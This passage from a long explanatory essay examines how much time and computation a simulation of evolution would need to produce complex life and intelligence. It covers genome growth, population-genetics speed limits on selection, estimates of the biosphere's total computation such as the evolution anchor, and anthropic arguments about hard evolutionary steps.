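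Extra computing might also fail to produce larger genomes if the simulated world is simple. Adami and colleagues concluded that simple environments produce only simple genomes, because a genome can't store information about its surroundings that isn't there. In such a world, a faster computer will only reach that limit sooner. Adami and colleagues also found that physical complexity is guaranteed to increase only when the environment stays fixed and fitness depends solely on an organism's own sequence. When the environment changes, complexity can fall as genes that are no longer useful disappear.

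A sounder calculation would ignore genome sizes and estimate how long it would take to simulate the history itself. Suppose a computer could already simulate all life on Earth in real time, and its speed then doubled every two years. Simulating 3.5 billion years would take about 60 years, three times as long as the ten-doublings answer, even with this very generous starting assumption.

### Steady growth or long pauses?

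The doubling time is an average, and Sharov's data points allow considerable variation around it. If eukaryotes appeared 2.05 billion years ago, the middle of his range, the functional genome doubled about every 570 million years between the first prokaryotes and the first eukaryotes, and about every 230 million years between eukaryotes and worms. The uncertainties are large enough that the true rate could have been constant, or could have included a billion years of little growth.

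Koonin made the case for bursts more fully in *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* (2007). Major groups such as bacteria, the main branches of eukaryotes and the animal phyla seem to appear suddenly, with their characteristic features already in place and no detectable intermediates. Most biologists attribute this to rapid branching whose traces have blurred over time, but Koonin proposed that the groups really did appear suddenly.

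Sharov and Gordon accept that the fossil record shows bursts of change but deny that complexity grows in bursts. They argue that a burst of new animal shapes can reuse existing genes and cell types, and that a species can spread across the world without becoming more complex. Conversely, an animal whose body stays the same for millions of years may be acquiring new molecular machinery the whole time. This is a fair reply to anyone who equates new body shapes with new complexity, but it doesn't address Koonin's objection in the review, which was about genome size.

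The newest defence of steady growth, Juckett's *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (2026), uses far more data. It plots 25,987 genomes and several other features, such as cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell. Extrapolating seven of these back to very simple starting points gave a mean date of 8.6 billion years ago. But the genomes belong to only a dozen groups plus one artificial cell, each with a single date, so the line is still fitted to only thirteen dates. Juckett also used total genome length, so the lungfish problem applies here too.

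The growth looks steady partly because of how complexity is measured. Gene number rises almost in step with genome length in prokaryotes but much more slowly in eukaryotes. Juckett restored the straight line by adding the logarithm of the number of cell types to the logarithm of the number of genes. Complexity may have shifted from genes to cell types, but a trend is hard to refute if a new term can be added to the measure whenever growth departs from it. Juckett presents the analysis as speculative and adopts a constant rate as the simplest assumption.

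*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) reports both steady growth and an abrupt change in the same data. The team measured genes in 33,627 genomes and estimated that average gene length has grown exponentially since the last universal common ancestor. Their fitted rate implies a doubling about every 690 million years, twice Sharov's figure, so the doubling time depends a good deal on what one measures.

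Proteins grew along with genes only until the average gene reached about 1,500 base pairs. After that, average protein length levelled off at around 500 amino acids, while genes kept growing by adding DNA that doesn't code for protein. In the model, this break comes about 2.6 billion years ago, close to the origin of eukaryotes. Muro and colleagues suggest that longer proteins had become too hard for evolution to find, and that it got past this limit by using noncoding DNA to control genes in new ways.

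The break is convincing because it appears directly in the comparison of genes and proteins across 6,519 species, but the explanation for it is less secure. The paper measures difficulty as elapsed time divided by gene length, and this ratio peaks for any quantity that grows exponentially from a starting value, whether or not the search has become harder. Growth in gene length also need not mean growth in function, because the paper's model multiplies gene lengths by random factors and includes no selection.

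Eukaryotes arose slowly, even if their origin counts as a burst of complexity. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) dates duplications in 135 gene families inherited from archaea and bacteria. The archaeal line leading to eukaryotes split from its closest known relatives about 3 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes came more than a billion years later. Between these events, the cell's internal skeleton, membrane compartments and nucleus seem to have developed in stages. Mitochondria, former bacteria that supply the cell with energy, arrived about 2.2 billion years ago, after 85% of the duplications in the genes inherited from archaea. The main branches of eukaryotes then separated within about 300 million years.

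*Eukaryogenesis*, a 2026 response, objects that Kay and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions from one kind of analysis, and considers it premature to reject theories in which mitochondria came first. The order of events is therefore still unsettled. If the long timescale holds up, the change from prokaryotes to eukaryotes looks like a jump partly because everything in between went extinct.

Current evidence fits neither steady exponential growth in biological complexity nor a few sudden leaps. Genomes seem to have reached bacterial size very early. The changes that produced eukaryotes then took a billion years to accumulate, with little change in outward appearance.

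If complexity grew steadily, an experimenter could measure progress over a short simulation and work out how long the rest would take. If it grew unevenly, a simulation might show no visible progress for the equivalent of a billion years, and the experimenter could not tell whether it was slowly assembling something new, had yet to pass a hard step (a change so improbable that a planet would usually become uninhabitable before it happened), or was permanently stuck.

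## How fast can natural selection add information to a genome?

Genome sizes give a rough idea of how quickly functional DNA has accumulated, and population geneticists have also tried to work out how quickly it could accumulate. Selection works only through differences in reproduction. If every organism left the same number of offspring, parents would pass on helpful and harmful variants equally often, and the genome would gain no information about the environment. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) shows mathematically that the rate at which selection raises fitness is proportional to the information a population acquires about its environment, and that both depend on how much fitness varies among its members. This variation is limited because organisms can have only so many offspring.

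### The simplest limit

Suppose a population stays the same size, its members reproduce by cloning, and the best half of each generation become parents. If a type makes up a fraction *p* of the generation, it can make up at most 2*p* of the parents, even if all its members survive. A type that starts as one in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over. Picking one type out of 1,024 equally common ones takes ten bits, so selection has supplied at most one bit per generation. If a fraction *f* of the population reproduces, the general limit is

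**bits per generation = log₂(1/f)**

The strictest possible breeder would keep only the best of *N* organisms, which supplies log₂ *N* bits. This is about 10 bits for a population of a thousand, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion, so a population a thousand times larger gains only about ten more bits. The breeder couldn't repeat this in the next generation, because the organisms would be nearly identical clones, with almost nothing to choose between until new mutations appeared.

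### Haldane's count of deaths

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reached a much stricter limit in 1957 by counting deaths. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reconstructs his argument. For a new version of a gene to replace an old one, carriers of the old version must die or fail to reproduce more often than carriers of the new one. These extra losses are called selective deaths. In a population of *N* organisms with one copy of each gene, a version that starts at frequency *p*₀ needs about −ln(*p*₀) × *N* selective deaths to take over. If it starts at one in 10,000, the number of selective deaths is 9.2 times the population. With two copies of each gene, as in humans, a typical figure is 18.4 times.

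The total number of selective deaths needed for one gene variant to replace another hardly depends on the size of its advantage, because a weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes proportionally longer to spread. Haldane allowed for total deaths of 20 to 30 times the population size per replacement, and guessed that selection could account for about 10% of deaths over the long term. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gives one replacement every 300 generations. If each replacement determines one letter of DNA, which carries at most two bits, selection adds less than a hundredth of a bit per generation.

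Proteins had changed faster than Haldane's calculation allowed, which helped persuade the geneticist Motoo Kimura that most changes in their sequences are neutral, not driven by selection. But the calculation was also flawed, because it compared the population with an ideal individual carrying every helpful variant then spreading, and such an individual probably doesn't exist. When Warren Ewens instead used the fittest individual likely to exist in a population of a million, the spacing fell from 300 generations to about 20 for variants with a 1% advantage.

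Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided the ideal individual altogether by treating surplus offspring as a budget. If each adult produces *k* offspring that could survive to replace it, the minimum spacing between replacements is

**n = −ln(p₀) ÷ ln(k)**

If *p*₀ is one in 10,000, the answer is 97 generations when *k* is 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, and 13 generations when *k* is 2.

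So the limit depends heavily on the share of deaths that are selective, and Haldane had little evidence for his figure of 10%. Matheson and colleagues estimated this share from an experiment that tracked the survival of 517 genotypes of thale cress in eight growing conditions. In all eight, it was much higher than 10%. The plants weren't living in natural conditions, so we can't assume the same share for wild species, but the experiment shows that 10% isn't a general ceiling. Matheson and colleagues conclude that no single formula gives the speed limit for every species, because much depends on whether selection happens before or after crowding limits the population.

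### From deaths to bits

*Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960) converted Haldane's cost of selection into a rate of information gain. The rate in bits per generation is the substitutional load (the fitness a population loses while one gene version replaces another) divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Kimura took Haldane's rate of one replacement every 300 generations and assumed that mutation rates evolve to minimize the total burden on the population. This gave a load of 0.199, or 0.29 bits per generation. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) repeated the result and estimated that higher animals had gained about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

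Kimura defined information by how improbable an outcome would have been by chance, so his bits don't correspond to letters of DNA. At 0.29 bits per generation and 300 generations per replacement, each replacement adds 87 bits, whereas choosing one of four letters takes only two. The number is so large because a new variant is very unlikely to take over a whole population by chance.

The next limit concerns bodies and behaviour instead of DNA. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a result from 1995. It measures the information in a species' visible traits, so a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Worden argued that if each pair of parents has *N* offspring on average, this information can grow in the long run by at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, with or without sexual reproduction. Four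 offspring per pair gives one bit. The forum essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* popularised the same arithmetic. In its example, parents have 16 children and two survive to reproduce, which gives three bits to be shared among all the variants under selection.

Worden's model assumes that an organism's genes determine its chance of having children regardless of its competitors. Worden acknowledges that the proof isn't rigorous. The limit applies only to long-term averages, so the descendants of blind moles might recover eyes within a few generations if the genes for eyes had survived unused.

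Two million years is about 100,000 human generations. If the limit of one bit per generation holds, selection could have added at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, to all our traits together in that time. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what other mammal brains already had.

### Why sex might raise the limit

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the best half survive to reproduce. Such a population can gain up to roughly one bit per generation without sex, and on the order of the square root of *G* bits with it.

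The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. If every site is good or bad at random, the average organism has *G*/2 good sites, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The best half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. With 10^8 sites, the standard deviation is 5,000, so one round of selection raises the average by about 4,000 good sites.

A population that reproduces by cloning can make the same jump once, but it soon consists of copies of its best member, which is only a few standard deviations above the original average. Sex reshuffles the good sites into new combinations every generation. This restores most of the spread, so selection can make another jump of similar size.

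Worden objects that MacKay's model is absurdly simple. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and one missing part can reduce it to zero.

MacKay's result still holds if the fitness effects of good sites multiply rather than add. If each good site multiplied fitness by 1.01, the organisms with the most good sites would still rank highest, so the best half would contain the same individuals. The objection is much stronger when the effect of one site depends on what is at the others, because reshuffling can then break up combinations that work.

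*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses an extreme case in which changing any site alters the effect of every other site. A population starts from a random genome of *L* sites and accepts helpful mutations one at a time until no single change would improve the genome. This takes only about ln(3*L* − 1) mutations, or about 17 for a genome with 5 million sites.

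Any further change would then do harm, so selection preserves all 5 million sites. Counting preserved sites would give 10 million bits, even though nearly all of those letters are still the random ones the genome started with. Real genes interact much less than this, but they do interact, so the estimates of functional DNA based on selection could overstate how much information selection has added.

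Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain why the earlier limits were so strict. They compare the outcomes of evolution with and without selection, count the difference in bits, and prove that

**information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C**

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 without sexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C*, called the cost of selection, measures how unequally members of the population reproduce. If exactly the best half reproduce, *C* is one bit. The early limits were just *C*, so the new limit is at least *N* times higher.

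The factor *N* appears because filling the next generation takes *N* separate draws of a parent, and selection can bias every draw. Strong selection wastes most of these draws. In a population of 100, a helpful mutation with one copy has a 1% chance of taking over by luck. To make its success certain, selection would have to let only its carrier reproduce. That takes 6.6 bits of selection and gains 6.6 bits of information, so each bit of selection yields one bit of information. A slight advantage raises the 1% chance only a little, but it takes so much less selection that each bit of selection can yield up to 100 bits of information.

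The maximum rate at which selection adds information can therefore grow in direct proportion to population size, but only while selection on each site is weak. When selection is strong enough to determine the outcome immediately, the maximum grows with the logarithm of population size.

### How long would 100 million bits take?

Selection preserves 64 megabytes of human DNA, which hold at most 5 × 10^8 bits. Suppose, as a round figure, that a functional genome holds 10^8 bits. The models define information differently, so the comparison is approximate.

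| Model | Bits per generation | Generations for 10^8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane's rate, two bits per replacement | 0.007 | 15 billion |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 340 million |
| Best half reproduce, no sex | 1 | 100 million |
| Hledík and colleagues' ceiling for a human-like population | 600 | 170,000 |
| MacKay's ideal case with sex | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The fourth row is a hypothetical example from Hledík and colleagues, with an effective population of 10,000 and a very low cost of selection. They don't think evolution moved that fast, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. MacKay's case would take about twice as long as the table suggests, because the gains shrink as bad sites become rare.

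Life has had about a trillion generations, 10,000 times as many as the one-bit limit requires and 100 million times as many as MacKay's ideal case requires. But most of those generations were microbes, and much of our functional DNA evolved later. If we assume one generation a year, our ancestors have had perhaps 500 million generations since the Cambrian. This is enough to add 10^8 bits at one bit per generation, but not at Haldane's rate.

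If we also count information that later disappeared, the margin is small. At the turnover rate that Rands and colleagues estimated, selection would have had to supply a little over 10^9 bits in those 500 million years, or about two per generation, if every letter held a full two bits. The true figure is lower, so this doesn't refute the limit of one bit per generation.

At one second per generation, a simulation would take 32,000 years to run a trillion generations, just over three years to run 10^8, and less than three hours to run 10^4. The two shorter times assume that selection always has useful variants to choose from and never loses what it has gained.

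### Why real genomes fall short

Mutation constantly damages the information that selection has stored. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins imagines a jailed geneticist who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. An accomplice catches one of the released flies and reads its genome. The length of the longest message that can get through measures how much information selection can maintain against mutation.

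In a cloning population, suppose each of *L* sites mutates with probability *u*. An offspring escapes mutation altogether with a probability of about *e*^(−*Lu*). If the best half reproduce, selection can keep every parent perfect only when more than half of the offspring escape, which requires

**L < ln 2 ÷ u ≈ 0.69 ÷ u**

At one copying error per thousand sites, selection can keep a genome of at most about 690 sites intact. In a longer genome, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this error threshold while studying how life began, when copying was probably much less accurate. An asexual organism with 10^8 essential sites would need fewer than seven errors per billion sites copied.

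Watkins found that sex raises this limit from roughly 1/*u* to roughly 1/*u*². At one error per thousand, the maximum becomes about 115,000 bits, spread over a very long genome in which selection only slightly favours the right value at each site. The calculation assumes that a child can inherit each site from any parent in the population. Simulations with two parents per child gave a somewhat lower maximum. Without sex, harsher selection in a larger population raises the limit only in proportion to the logarithm of the population's size.

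A programmer can lower the mutation rate to protect a large genome, but a lower rate also supplies fewer new variants, which can slow the genome's improvement. In one set of simulations by Hledík and colleagues, a site with a weak advantage took on the order of 1/*u* generations to accumulate its information, where *u* is the mutation rate. This was about 10,000 generations at the rate they used.

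In small populations, chance can also outweigh selection, an effect called genetic drift. Drift dominates when a variant's advantage is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size. In an effective population of 10,000, selection has little effect on a variant with an advantage of one in 100,000. Michael Lynch has argued that drift explains the link between small populations and large genomes.

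Weakly selected sites keep some information despite drift. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites each, where the right value at a site raised fitness by 1%. Selection was too weak to fix the right value reliably, and each site held only 0.088 bits. Together, the sites held 88 bits, at a very low cost of selection. But storing 10^8 bits at this density would take more than a billion sites, so a simulation that relied on weak selection would need long genomes as well as many organisms.

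Selection must also continue in order to preserve the information already in a genome. In the simulations, the cost of selection persisted after information had stopped growing, because new mutations kept appearing. When selection is strong, each unit of cost can maintain only about 0.69/*u* bits. Weak selection with free recombination can maintain much more per unit of cost, and for typical species the resulting limit is far larger than the genome. Hledík and colleagues therefore suspect that genome size or other factors matter more in practice. The cost rises when sites interact or lie so close together that offspring inherit them as a block.

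### What can a larger population do?

Extra processors allow a simulation to include more organisms per generation. This arguably helps more than the one-bit argument suggests, because rare mutations appear sooner in a large population.

Suppose a particular mutation occurs once in a million births. A population of 1,000 will wait 1,000 generations for it on average, while a population of a million will see it about once per generation. A thousandfold larger population also shortens the wait about a thousandfold when evolution must cross a fitness valley, where one mutation is harmful alone but beneficial with a second. The chance of both appearing in the same birth is one in 10^12. But a first mutation that lowers fitness by 1% persists for about 100 generations on average, which gives the second mutation time to appear and raises the chance per birth to about one in 10^10. A population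 of a million then waits about 10,000 generations for the pair, and a population of a billion waits about ten. Many new mutants die out by chance, so the actual waits would be longer, but their ratio would still be about a thousand.

Wider valleys quickly eliminate this advantage. In the same example, each additional harmful step requires a population 10,000 times larger to cross the valley in the same time. Sex can slow the crossing further by separating mutations that are useful only together, although it speeds up evolution when each mutation helps by itself.

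The organisms also need to form one population. Studying Haldane's limit in changing environments, Nunney found that a large linked population could adapt where its parts could not if they were isolated. A thousand processors running separate small populations would therefore lose some of the benefit of size. Keeping only the best organisms is also a poor substitute for a large population. Hledík and colleagues note that in breeding and genetic algorithms, selection beyond a certain strength speeds up early progress but reduces the long-term response, because the population loses diversity.

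After a helpful mutation appears, it still has to spread. In the standard model, a variant with advantage *s* takes about (2/*s*) × ln *N* generations to go from one copy to nearly the whole population. With a 1% advantage, that is about 2,800 generations in a population of a million and 4,100 in a population of a billion, so spreading takes longer in the larger population. Many mutations can spread at the same time, especially with sex, but if one helps only after another has become common, the two must spread one after the other. More processors can't shorten the time this takes. That would require simulating each generation faster, and individual processors are no longer speeding up as they once did.

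## How much computation did evolution on Earth use, and would one run be enough?

The speed limits on selection mainly affect how long a simulation would take. Several people have tried to estimate how much computing it would need by adding up the work that life on Earth has already done. Their totals range from about 10^40 to 10^60 operations, because some counted letters of DNA, some counted nerve cells and others started from sunlight.

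### Counting DNA

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, multiplied the number of living cells by their average genome size. The world's 5 × 10^30 prokaryotic cells have about 3.2 million base pairs each, or 1.6 × 10^37 in all. Plants have far fewer cells, but their genomes average about 6 billion base pairs, which adds another 3.6 × 10^37. Everything else, from animals to viruses, adds less than 2%. The total is 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, give or take 3.6 × 10^37.

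Nearly all of this DNA duplicates DNA somewhere else. Landenmark and colleagues counted every copy because each organism interacts separately with its surroundings. That makes sense for bacteria, since a simulation would have to work out the fate of each one even if their genomes were identical, but less sense for the cells of one tree, because they mostly live or die together.

They converted this stock of DNA into a speed by multiplying it by 30 bases per second, a typical transcription rate. The result is 1.6 × 10^39 bases per second, about 10^22 times the processing rate of the fastest supercomputer of the time. At that rate, life would have transcribed about 2 × 10^56 bases in 3.5 billion years.

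This figure is far too high. Thirty bases per second is the speed of one enzyme moving along a strand, so the multiplication assumes a separate enzyme on every base, but each enzyme covers dozens of bases. Most DNA is also idle at any moment. Landenmark and colleagues cite an estimate that active *E. coli* transcribe about a quarter of their genes, and they expect the share in nature to be much lower.

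Mahoney's estimate of 10^50 operations, which Yampolskiy quotes from a 2015 Quora answer, starts from almost the same amount of DNA. It assumes 10^31 cells with a million base pairs each, or 10^37 base pairs. If cells divide about every 10^6 seconds (12 days), they have divided 10^11 times in 3 billion years, and life has copied 10^48 base pairs. Mahoney raised the total a hundredfold to include transcription and protein synthesis.

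The same inputs imply that about 10^42 cells have ever lived, which is probably too many, since microbes deep underground can take years to divide. There are about 10^42 possible DNA sequences of 70 letters, so life could have tried each of them once if every cell had tested a different one. But a typical gene has about a thousand letters, so evolution can't have found its genomes by trying every possibility, as the computer scientist Eric Baum argued from a similar count.

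Counts of copied letters also leave out most of the computation needed to evaluate fitness. Working out whether a bacterium finds food, escapes viruses and divides would take far more computation than copying its million letters of DNA, and Mahoney's total includes almost none of that work.

### Counting neurons

For animals, much of that extra work happens in the nervous system, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons (nerve cells). They used an estimate of 10^19 living insects and assumed that each has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to account for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million of us, with under 10^18 neurons altogether.

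The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real neuron, takes 1.2 million, and more detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as that. A model that treats groups of neurons as units might need only 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to fit a billion years of evolution into one year, which multiplies the required speed by 10^9. They give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one doesn't:

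- **Least detail:** 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 1 FLOP/s = 10^34 FLOP/s
- **Most detail:** 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s = 1.2 × 10^44 FLOP/s

The least demanding case therefore needs 1,000 times more computation than the published range implies. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range for the whole run is roughly 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP. With the simple 1,000-FLOP/s neuron, the run takes 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

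The best-known total is lower. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long report on when AI might have an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. One of its six methods, the evolution anchor, estimated the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give the inputs:

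**10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP**

The first number is a billion years, rounded down. The last is Cotra's estimate for a nematode, a tiny worm that stands in for the average ancestor. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's population has about 3 × 10^23 neurons running at about 33 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate has about 33 times as many neurons and, in the simple model, 30 times as much computation per neuron, which makes their rate a thousand times higher than Cotra's.

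*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) provides another way to check the rate, starting from the mass of carbon in animals. The world's animals contain about 2 billion tonnes of it. If 1% of that is in brains, and each neuron contains a billionth of a gram, there are about 2 × 10^22 neurons. At 1,000 operations per second each, they perform 2 × 10^25 operations per second, close to Cotra's 10^25. The agreement is partly luck, since Kurian assumes about a fifteenth as many neurons as Cotra but 30 times as many operations per neuron.

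Cotra treated 10^41 FLOP as a soft upper bound, assuming that human engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to take totals this large seriously as a guide to how much computation AI requires. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The population in Cotra's estimate would have performed that many operations in about two seconds.

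### Counting energy

Another approach is to start from the energy that reached the Earth, which limits how much computation life can have done because computation uses energy. This avoids choosing a model of the neuron.

The link between the two is the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit can cost at a given temperature:

**E = k × T × ln 2**

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which reduces the disorder inside the computer. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so the computer must release at least a little heat. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm day, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. Reversible computers, which never erase anything, could in principle avoid releasing this heat.

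Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, applied the limit to the whole planet. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe the calculation, the Earth absorbs and re-radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, this would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is about 300 kelvins, not 3 | 2 |
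| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most sunlight does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 |

These deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The third deduction may be too large for some processes. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* reports a 2017 finding by Chris Kempes and colleagues that cells use energy within a factor of ten of the Landauer limit when they add a building block to a protein.

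Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the assumption that the average joule of sunlight supports no more computation than a joule used by a human brain, or by a whole human body. This gave upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the brain and 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the body. Their best guesses were several hundred times lower.

The assumption is reasonable, but these ceilings are less firm than they look. A common estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget, 4 × 10^33 joules, would support 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight, but even that share would support 2 × 10^44 FLOP. The published ceilings must therefore depend on much lower figures for either the brain's computing rate or the share of energy that counts. Ahuja and Schmidt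 themselves note that estimates of the brain's computing rate vary by more than nine orders of magnitude.

They also raise the more basic problem that simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself, so a limit on how much life computed doesn't limit how much computation a computer would need to imitate it. For example, water does no arithmetic as it flows downhill, but a program may need to do a great deal to predict its path.

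### Why the totals disagree

Two further estimates are much larger. Kurian conjectures that eukaryotes have performed up to 10^60 operations, based on bundles of protein fibres in their cells that respond to ultraviolet light about 10^13 times per second. If each cell has 100 such bundles, Kurian's inputs give a little under 10^59 operations over the age of the Earth. Experiments have confirmed the optical effect, but they don't show that cells use it to process information or that a simulation would have to include it.

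*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by Meandering Moose, objects that evolution acted on whole organisms and their surroundings, so a true upper bound should include every molecule. It assumes one FLOP per second for each of the 10^28 atoms in a person, then multiplies by 10^10 people, by a million for other life and the environment, and by 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^60 FLOP. Simulating an atom for a second would take more than one FLOP, and the factor of a million is a guess.

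| Estimate | What it counts | Years covered | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | Sunlight used as efficiently as by a human body | 1 billion | At most 2 × 10^40 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Sunlight used as efficiently as by a human brain | 1 billion | At most 6 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | Activity of nervous systems | 1 billion | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | Simulated neurons, from least to most detail | 1 billion | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 |
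| Erdil | Sunlight, after deductions | 1 billion | 10^45 |
| Mahoney, copying only | Letters of DNA copied | 3 billion | 10^48 |
| Mahoney, all operations | Copying, transcription and protein-making | 3 billion | 10^50 |
| Landenmark and colleagues' rate, extended | Every letter transcribed without pause | 3.5 billion | 2 × 10^56 |
| Kurian | Light-driven events in protein fibres | 4.5 billion | At most 10^60 |
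| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Atoms of organisms and surroundings | 1 billion | 10^60 |

The operations in the last column aren't interchangeable. Neither copying a letter of DNA nor a flash of light in a protein is a FLOP. Only the last row includes the computation needed to simulate the organisms' surroundings.

The neuron counts have a serious gap for anyone who wants to watch cells become animals. Nervous systems have existed for less than a quarter of life's history. Before the first neuron, evolution had produced photosynthesis, the cell nucleus, mitochondria, sex and the first multicellular bodies. Cotra's total includes no computation for any of this, or for plants or fungi at any date. It also leaves out the immune systems and developing embryos of the animals it does include.

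Mahoney's inputs suggest how much computation a total of 10^41 FLOP leaves out. If 10^42 cells have lived, that total allows a tenth of an operation per cell. Even if Mahoney overstated the number of cells a thousandfold, the same total would allow only 100 operations over a cell's entire life. The programs in the digital primordial soup, which were far simpler than any bacterium, could use 512 instructions at a time.

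The evolution anchor therefore estimates the computation needed to evolve a brain, assuming the animal that houses it already exists. A simulation that began with single cells could take less than 10^41 FLOP only if it simulated far fewer organisms than have lived on Earth.

Neuron counts can also overestimate the computation needed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an experimenter could probably test an organism's abilities with far less computation than it takes to simulate every neuron throughout its life. Most of the neural activity in the total occurs in insects and worms, and we don't know how much of it was necessary for selection to favor better brains over worse ones.

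### Does our existence show that evolution usually succeeds?

These totals describe a single successful run, and the number of runs an experimenter would need depends on how often evolution succeeds. We can infer little about that rate from our own existence because of an observation selection effect: only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to study the record. Shulman and Bostrom mention an extreme possibility in which intelligence evolves on one in 10^1000 planets with life.

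Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence of how often intelligence evolves. Suppose that on one theory it evolves on a tenth of planets with life, and on another it evolves on one in a billion. Someone who accepts the Self-Sampling Assumption reasons as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. On both theories, every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so for this person our existence doesn't favour either theory.

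Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we should also favour theories on which more observers exist. If the number of living planets is the same, the first theory predicts 100 million times as many observers, so it becomes 100 million times more likely relative to the second. This would greatly improve the experimenter's chances. But the same rule would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we had given that idea any chance beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence.

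Even under the Self-Indication Assumption, our late arrival suggests that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, typically taking several billion years, rather than as easy as possible. If it usually evolved within a few hundred million years, few observers would live on a planet where it took 4.5 billion.

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from the same late arrival. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve, and by more recent estimates the Earth will have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years before the brightening Sun evaporates its oceans. Carter saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should resemble the lifetime of a star. If it were equally likely to fall within any power of ten from a million to 10^16 years, there would be only a one in ten chance that it lay between 1 and 10 billion years. A much shorter time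 would make our late appearance surprising. The most likely explanation is therefore that the typical time is much longer, in which case nearly all planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and Earth is one of the exceptions.

In 2021, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied similar reasoning to earlier transitions, including the origins of eukaryotes and of sexual reproduction. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This conclusion depends on broad prior assumptions about those times, and they acknowledged that it would not hold if the transitions had happened repeatedly or if something other than rare chance explained the delays.

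It could fail if the star affects the speed of evolution. *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, by the astrophysicist Mario Livio, argues that the similarity of the two times doesn't have to mean civilisations are rare. For example, if life on land needs an ozone layer, and the star's light helps determine how soon one forms, then the two times are linked and their similarity isn't a coincidence.

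### Hard steps and easy ones

Carter supposed that the path to intelligence included a few hard steps, each likely to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone must open five locks, one after another, by guessing. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, but the person has only one hour, and we hear only about people who succeed. In a typical success, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual times. The other three each take about a quarter of an hour, because people who took much longer usually ran out of time.

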